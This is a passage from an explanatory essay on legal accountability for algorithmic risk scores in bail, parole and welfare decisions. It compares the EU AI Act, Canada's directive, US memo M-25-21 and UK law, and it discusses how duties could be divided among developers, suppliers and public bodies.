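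Shared causation is a bigger obstacle when a claimant has to prove that the score changed his own result. In the Dane County trial, among people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, the judge required it from 43% when the assessment was hidden and 52% when it was shown. If seeing the assessment never led the judge to drop cash bail he would otherwise have required, it made the difference for about 9 of every 52 people who faced cash bail after he saw it, or roughly one in six. Civil courts normally require proof that a claim is more likely true than not. On these figures alone, all 52 claims would fail, including those of the 9 people who lost out because of the assessment, since each claimant could show only about a one-in-six chance that it changed his result.

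An English prisoner would face the same difficulty. In *R (Faulkner) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2013), the UK Supreme Court awarded £6,500 to a man whose parole hearing came late, because he would probably have left prison about ten months earlier if it had been on time. Another prisoner, Sturnham, had not shown that he would have gone free any sooner, so the court awarded him £300 for the anxiety and frustration of waiting. These cases concerned delay, which breaches the human right to a prompt review of detention. A prisoner with a wrong score would have to establish a breach of his rights and then show that the parole board would probably have released him if the score had been right.

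In the invented parole case, if the officer had recorded a first judgement of "medium" before seeing the score, that record would be better evidence than an average. The prisoner would still have to show that the board usually released people whom its officers rated "medium".

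## Duties on developers, public bodies and officials

Damages are of little use to someone who cannot prove that a risk score changed the official's decision. Duties that stop a bad score from reaching the official would help him more. Several governments have begun to write such duties for AI and automated decisions, but they apply under different conditions. In the European Union they depend on what a tool is for, in Canada on whether it assists an official, and in the US federal government on how far a decision rests on its output. The same score can therefore carry heavy duties in one country and almost none in another.

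### The EU's test of purpose

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the uses that count as high-risk, including judging whether people qualify for essential public benefits, assessing the risk that someone will reoffend, and examining visa applications.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or a "preparatory" task before someone else's assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and scoring a person's likely behaviour is profiling. A supplier therefore can't claim the exemption by arguing that a risk score only prepares for an official's assessment.

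The European Commission interprets "preparatory" narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), even apart from the rule on profiling. The term covers general information, such as the text of the relevant law, but not a recommendation or evaluation about a particular case. Software that sorts a prisoner's convictions and probation reports into a file can qualify, but software that estimates his risk of reoffending cannot, even with a human reviewer. The Commission also treats a tool that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk, even if a caseworker investigates every flag, because a flag exposes the claimant to delay, suspension or refusal.

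The guidelines are a draft and will not bind the courts. But the rule on profiling is in the Act itself, so a supplier of risk scores would gain little if the Commission took a more lenient view of preparatory tasks.

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on the use the supplier intended, which the European Commission would judge from the instructions, contracts and sales material together. A supplier cannot avoid this classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its brochure promotes them.

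### A delay until 2027, or 2030

The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. If a tool meant for public authorities is already on the market by then, its supplier and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes its design.

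This grace period covers a type of product, so a supplier that sells one copy before December 2027 can keep selling the same design to other agencies. The rule also gives agencies a reason not to update old models. If an agency re-estimated an old model's weights in 2028, that might count as a significant change and bring the duties forward, while an agency that kept its outdated weights could wait until 2030.

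The EU's postponement covers the rule that makes an AI system high-risk, but not every provision that refers to high-risk systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, the duty to register these systems formally applied from 2 August 2026. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, was not postponed either. Someone who relied on it before December 2027 would probably face the objection that the system did not yet legally count as high-risk.

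### What the supplier and the agency owe

Under the Act, the "provider" is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. This is usually the supplier. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system, here the public body.

The provider must manage the system's risks, check its data for bias, test its accuracy, describe its known limits in the instructions, and correct or withdraw the system if it breaks the rules. Providers of benefit and reoffending tools check their own compliance, without outside approval. Under Article 14, the provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. A screen like OxRec's, which leaves out the weight of each answer, would be hard to defend under that article.

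Article 26 requires the public body to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. The body must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

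Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask the public body what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the decision rests on the system's output and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful. Unlike the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not depend on whether a human took part. It could therefore help a prisoner refused parole, whom the GDPR does not cover, unless EU or national law restricts the right.

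None of these articles places a duty on the officer personally. Her agency must train her and give her authority, so if she lacks either, the agency has failed in its duty.

A public body can also be a provider. The Dutch probation organisations turned a published formula into their own software, which probably makes them both provider and deployer of OxRec. The Oxford researchers only published the formula and helped to adapt it, so they may be neither. An agency can also become a provider without intending to. If an official in the EU used a general chatbot to score benefit claimants, much as DOGE staff used one to sort grants, the agency would have given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and might take on all the provider's duties.

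The July 2026 amendments ease that change of roles by requiring the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and ways the system fails, and to allow access for testing. The original provider can be fined if it does not. But it owes none of this help if it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. An agency that used the chatbot that way anyway would have to test it without the original provider's help.

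### Is a regression artificial intelligence?

A tool with a high-risk purpose falls outside the Act if it isn't AI. The Act's definition of AI covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions. OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. The Dutch Inspectorate classified OxRec as AI in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* and expected the Act to apply to it from 2030, but the probation organisations disagreed.

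Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* ("What falls under the AI Act"), examine the dispute over whether the Act covers OxRec. The Inspectorate reasoned that OxRec had learned from data, because its developers estimated the weights from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners whose later offences they knew. But people chose the thirteen facts and the form of the equation, and the computer only calculated the weights. A neural network can do more, such as discovering by itself that young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group.

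But some spam filters also only estimate weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call those machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues note that researchers often distinguish the two fields by purpose, using statistics to explain relationships and machine learning to predict new cases. OxRec's developers built it to predict.

The line between OxRec and similar tools is no clearer. The Inspectorate held that the Static-99R, the checklist for sexual offences, is not AI because people devised its scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues find this unconvincing, because those rules also rest on statistical research. To them, the Act's exclusion of human-written rules seems meant for simpler software, such as a program that finds every customer who bought a certain product. On the Inspectorate's view, an officer could assess two men with different tools, only one of which the Act covers,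 although both scores might affect how long the men stay in prison.

Bijlsma and colleagues leave it to the EU's Court of Justice to decide how broadly to read the Act. They fear that a broad reading would turn it into a law on statistics, covering everyday methods in schools, banks and hospitals, and that a narrow one would exclude the scores about people's liberty that legislators had in mind. The broad reading seems the lesser danger. The heavy duties apply only to high-risk uses, so a factory that uses a regression to predict machine breakdowns would have very few duties. A narrow reading would give suppliers a legal reason to prefer simple formulas, and OxRec shows that errors in such formulas can go unnoticed for years.

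### Canada, the United States and Britain

Canada's federal government avoids this dispute in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 and revised in 2025. The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, and its definition mentions regression and rule-based systems. Before using a tool, a department must assess its likely impact on people and publish the result. It must also test for bias, monitor outcomes, tell people about the tool and explain decisions to them.

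The directive sets four impact levels, and at the two highest a human must make the final decision. It applies regardless of how strongly the score influences that person. Departments must also secure the right to examine and test a supplier's proprietary software, which would have helped the Welsh police in *Bridges*. The directive is weak on enforcement because it is government policy, not a statute. A claimant cannot sue for damages just because a federal department broke it. It also binds only federal bodies, so a provincial welfare agency can ignore it.

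In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum issued in April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Having a human review the output doesn't automatically exempt the tool. Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train staff and offer people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the tool, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

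The word "a" before "principal basis" matters because a decision can have more than one. An agency could still argue that a score only pointed an official to evidence, and that she based her decision on the evidence. The memo limits this argument by listing uses it presumes are high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption. The memo does not cover state courts, county child-protection offices or state benefit agencies, so it would not have protected Eric Loomis or the people whom Michigan's software accused.

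Britain has no general AI statute. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, describes its approach as "soft law", guidance meant to influence public bodies without binding them. Under this guidance, public bodies should assess a tool's impact before buying it and decide in advance what would make them stop using it. The main criticism, Sales reports, is that nothing ensures they will follow the guidance when budgets are tight and automation is expected to save money. He expects judicial review to fill many of the gaps.

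The Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends legal reforms, added automated decisions by public bodies to its programme of work in 2025. If it proposes a statute, Canada's trigger would be the best starting point of the three because it covers simple formulas and nobody has to measure a score's influence before the duties begin.

### One fraud score under six rules

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, a welfare agency buys a tool, new to the market, that gives each claimant a risk score for fraud and flags everyone who scores 50% or above. An official then decides whether to stop payment. To measure how much the flag affects these decisions, the agency hides it in a random selection of cases. When officials can't see the flag, they stop payment in 2 of every 100 flagged claims.

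If seeing the flag raises the number of cases in which officials stop payment from 2 to 12 in every 100, it has changed 10 outcomes, an influence of 10%. At 50% influence, officials stop payment in 52 of the 100 cases, and at 95%, in 97. These figures assume that a flag never persuades an official to keep paying someone she would otherwise have cut off. The table applies each jurisdiction's rules as if the agency were located there.

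| Rule | 10% influence | 50% influence | 95% influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| EU GDPR, Article 22: score counts as the decision | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A: no meaningful human involvement | Not if officials really review each case | Same | Same, but harder for the agency to show |
| Canadian directive (federal bodies) | Applies | Applies | Applies |
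| US memo M-25-21 (federal agencies): "principal basis" | Probably not, unless the presumption applies | Arguable | Yes |
| Equality duty in Great Britain | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The AI Act's duties would not apply at any of the three levels if the Court of Justice decided that the tool's formula was not AI. Article 86 is also less certain to apply than the rest of the Act. At 10% influence, the agency could tell a claimant that it stopped his payment because of undeclared wages, and that the score was only the reason someone had looked. The claimant would answer that nobody would have found the wages without the score. Article 86's phrase "on the basis of the output" does not clearly settle which is right.

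Triggers that depend on influence have a more basic weakness, because influence is a percentage and harm also depends on volume. Suppose this agency flags 20,000 people a year. At 10% influence, 2,000 of them lose their payments because of the flag. At a smaller agency that flags 1,000 people a year, with 95% influence, 950 do. The triggers would probably apply to the smaller agency and not the larger one, although the larger one's tool changes the outcome for more than twice as many people.

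The agency also cannot measure how much the score influences decisions until officials are using it. If the agency had to validate the score only once its influence was high, the first claimants would be exposed to any errors that validation would have caught. Influence may also rise without any change to the software, for example if a backlog leaves officials ten minutes for a case that used to take an hour. Testing therefore has to start before influence is high, though high influence is a reasonable trigger for extra safeguards, such as a second review before payment stops.

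### Whether human oversight excuses a bad tool

Most of these rules rely partly on the official to catch the tool's mistakes. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, attacked that reliance in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. His argument has four steps:

1. Governments allow a controversial tool on condition that a person oversees it.
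2. Research suggests that people are often bad at this oversight. They miss errors, or override the tool in ways that make decisions worse or less fair.
3. The condition therefore offers much less protection than it promises.
4. Because the protection looks real, governments adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to defend or reject, and the person nearest the decision takes the blame when they fail.

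Green wants the agency to justify the tool before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all, and produce evidence that staff can oversee the tool in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Research on child protection gives good reason to doubt that the second step holds generally, because caseworkers in Allegheny County and in the trial by Grimon and Mills often handled scores well. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did not. These findings fit Green's proposal better than his pessimism. If oversight works in one office and fails in another, an agency needs evidence from its own office.

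Another reply is that officials do more than correct errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a human may also be there to protect a person's dignity, justify the result or carry responsibility, and that lawmakers should specify which role they want. An officer who listens to a prisoner explain his plans does something worthwhile even if she never spots a miscalculated score. This is a good reason to keep her involved, but not to trust the score. It also strengthens Green's complaint, because an officer who must by law listen, explain and audit software is likely to do the auditing badly.

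An agency that cannot meet Green's demand for evidence will fall back on officials working alone, and nobody asks them to prove their accuracy. In New York, ICE's officers were detaining most low-risk people even when the software could still recommend release. A fair version of Green's rule would compare officials' decisions with and without the tool, instead of requiring the tool to be perfect.

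Even with these qualifications, he is right about the order of the checks. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not expressly require an agency to show that its staff catch mistakes. The Dutch probation organisations could promise that a professional always made the final choice, but that did not correct a swapped formula. In *Bridges*, too, an officer's check did not excuse the police from examining the software.

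### Three places to put the duty

Reformers who accept that someone must check the tool still disagree about whom the law should hold to it.

One proposal is to treat influential scores as decisions, as the Court of Justice did in SCHUFA. The reasoning is that a score that determines nearly every outcome affects people as much as a decision does, so whoever produces it should owe them the same protection. The main objection is that people get no protection when a score's influence falls below the threshold for counting as a decision. The threshold also gives agencies a reason to overstate how independent their officials are. Another difficulty is that scorers may not know how their customers use the scores.

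A different approach is to keep the duty with the public body and forbid the body to pass it on. The legislature gave the power to that body, which chose the tool and can stop using it. The person affected also usually deals only with that body and may not know the supplier's name. English law already tends towards this approach. Besides *Bridges*, Sales discusses *R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), about people whose monthly wages arrived early when payday fell on a weekend. The benefit system counted two months' pay in one period and cut their benefit. The government argued that simple inputs made it possible to automate awards for millions of people, but the Court of Appeal found it irrational to ignore the hardship this caused.

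The main objection is that a public body may be unable to do what the law requires. A small council may employ no statistician, and its supplier may refuse to show it the code. If a hundred councils each spend €20,000 testing the same software, they spend €2 million on work the supplier could have done once. A supplier's refusal is a weaker excuse for a council than a lack of staff, because the council can decline to buy a tool it may not inspect. Councils that buy together could also insist on access that none of them would get alone.

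The AI Act comes closest to binding developers and suppliers directly. Sales points out that it shifts the burden from the public bodies that use AI to the private contractors that provide it, whereas the GDPR places the burden mainly on the controller. The argument for this shift is that suppliers know their products best and can correct a fault for every customer at once. He adds that public bodies must still make sure the provider has met its obligations, which reduces the risk that they will simply accept rules made by private companies.

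But a supplier does not control everything that makes a score wrong. It may never learn that an agency counts volunteering as work, or applies a threshold for prisoners to people who have never been in prison. An agency may also take the supplier's declaration of compliance as proof that no further checks are needed, although the supplier made that declaration about its own product. The duty should fall on whoever does the work. In the OxRec case, the public bodies wrote the faulty program themselves, so a law aimed only at private contractors would not have covered them.

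Sales concludes that no single mechanism is enough, and the three proposals are compatible. The best default is to leave the public body answerable for every score it uses, however little influence the score has, because only that body is involved in every case. Developers should have a separate duty to test their software and disclose its limits, which the public body can enforce by contract and a regulator by fines. When a score strongly influences a decision, the person scored should have additional protections.

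### Dividing the work

A public body can answer for a tool without doing all the work itself. Validating the tool requires records of what happened to the people it scored, which the public body usually holds or can obtain. The supplier can't do the validation alone, and it has an interest in a good result. The public body can hire a university to do the analysis, and several agencies can pool their records if each also checks the tool on its own population.

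The developer should test the code, because it has the program and the formula and can do this with the least work. The public body should still run the developer's example cases before launch and after every update. For a formula with thirteen questions, this might take an afternoon.

Developers should disclose a model's limits because they know best what they left out. But a formula's author can't follow every later use, and a researcher who publishes in a journal should not owe the same duties as a company that sells the finished tool. The supplier should pass the developer's warnings on to the public body, which should put them where officials will see them. A warning such as "This score assumes that the person has no severe mental illness" should appear on the screen beside the score, because officials are unlikely to see it on page 90 of a manual.

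Article 26 requires public bodies to keep automatic logs but does not expressly require them to record when an official overrides the score. They should record both the score and the official's conclusion, and ask officials for brief reasons when they override the score and in a sample of cases where they agree with it.

The duty to suspend a tool is the hardest to carry out, since the organisation that must stop using it also depends on it. The Dutch Inspectorate thought it logical to pause OxRec if the faults could not be repaired soon, but it had not studied the consequences, and the probation organisations told it that a pause would seriously disrupt their work. A public body should therefore plan for suspension before launch, by keeping a way to decide cases without the score and naming a person who can order the suspension. A regulator should be able to order it if that person hesitates.

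| Duty | Best placed to perform it | Why | What the others must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the score | Public body, with independent analysts | It has or can obtain the outcomes for its own population | Developer explains the method; supplier provides the data its software holds |
| Test the code | Whoever writes the software, usually the supplier | It can compare the program with the formula | Developer publishes worked examples; public body runs them before launch and after updates |
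| Disclose limits | Developer for the model, supplier for the software | Each knows what it left out or changed | Public body passes the warnings to officials and to the people it scores |
| Log overrides | Public body | It sees the score, the conclusion and the later outcome across all cases | Supplier builds the log; official records her reasons and reports scores that make no sense |
| Suspend the tool | Public body, through a named senior manager | It can stop every official from using the score at once | Supplier warns all its customers of a fault; regulator orders a pause if the public body delays |
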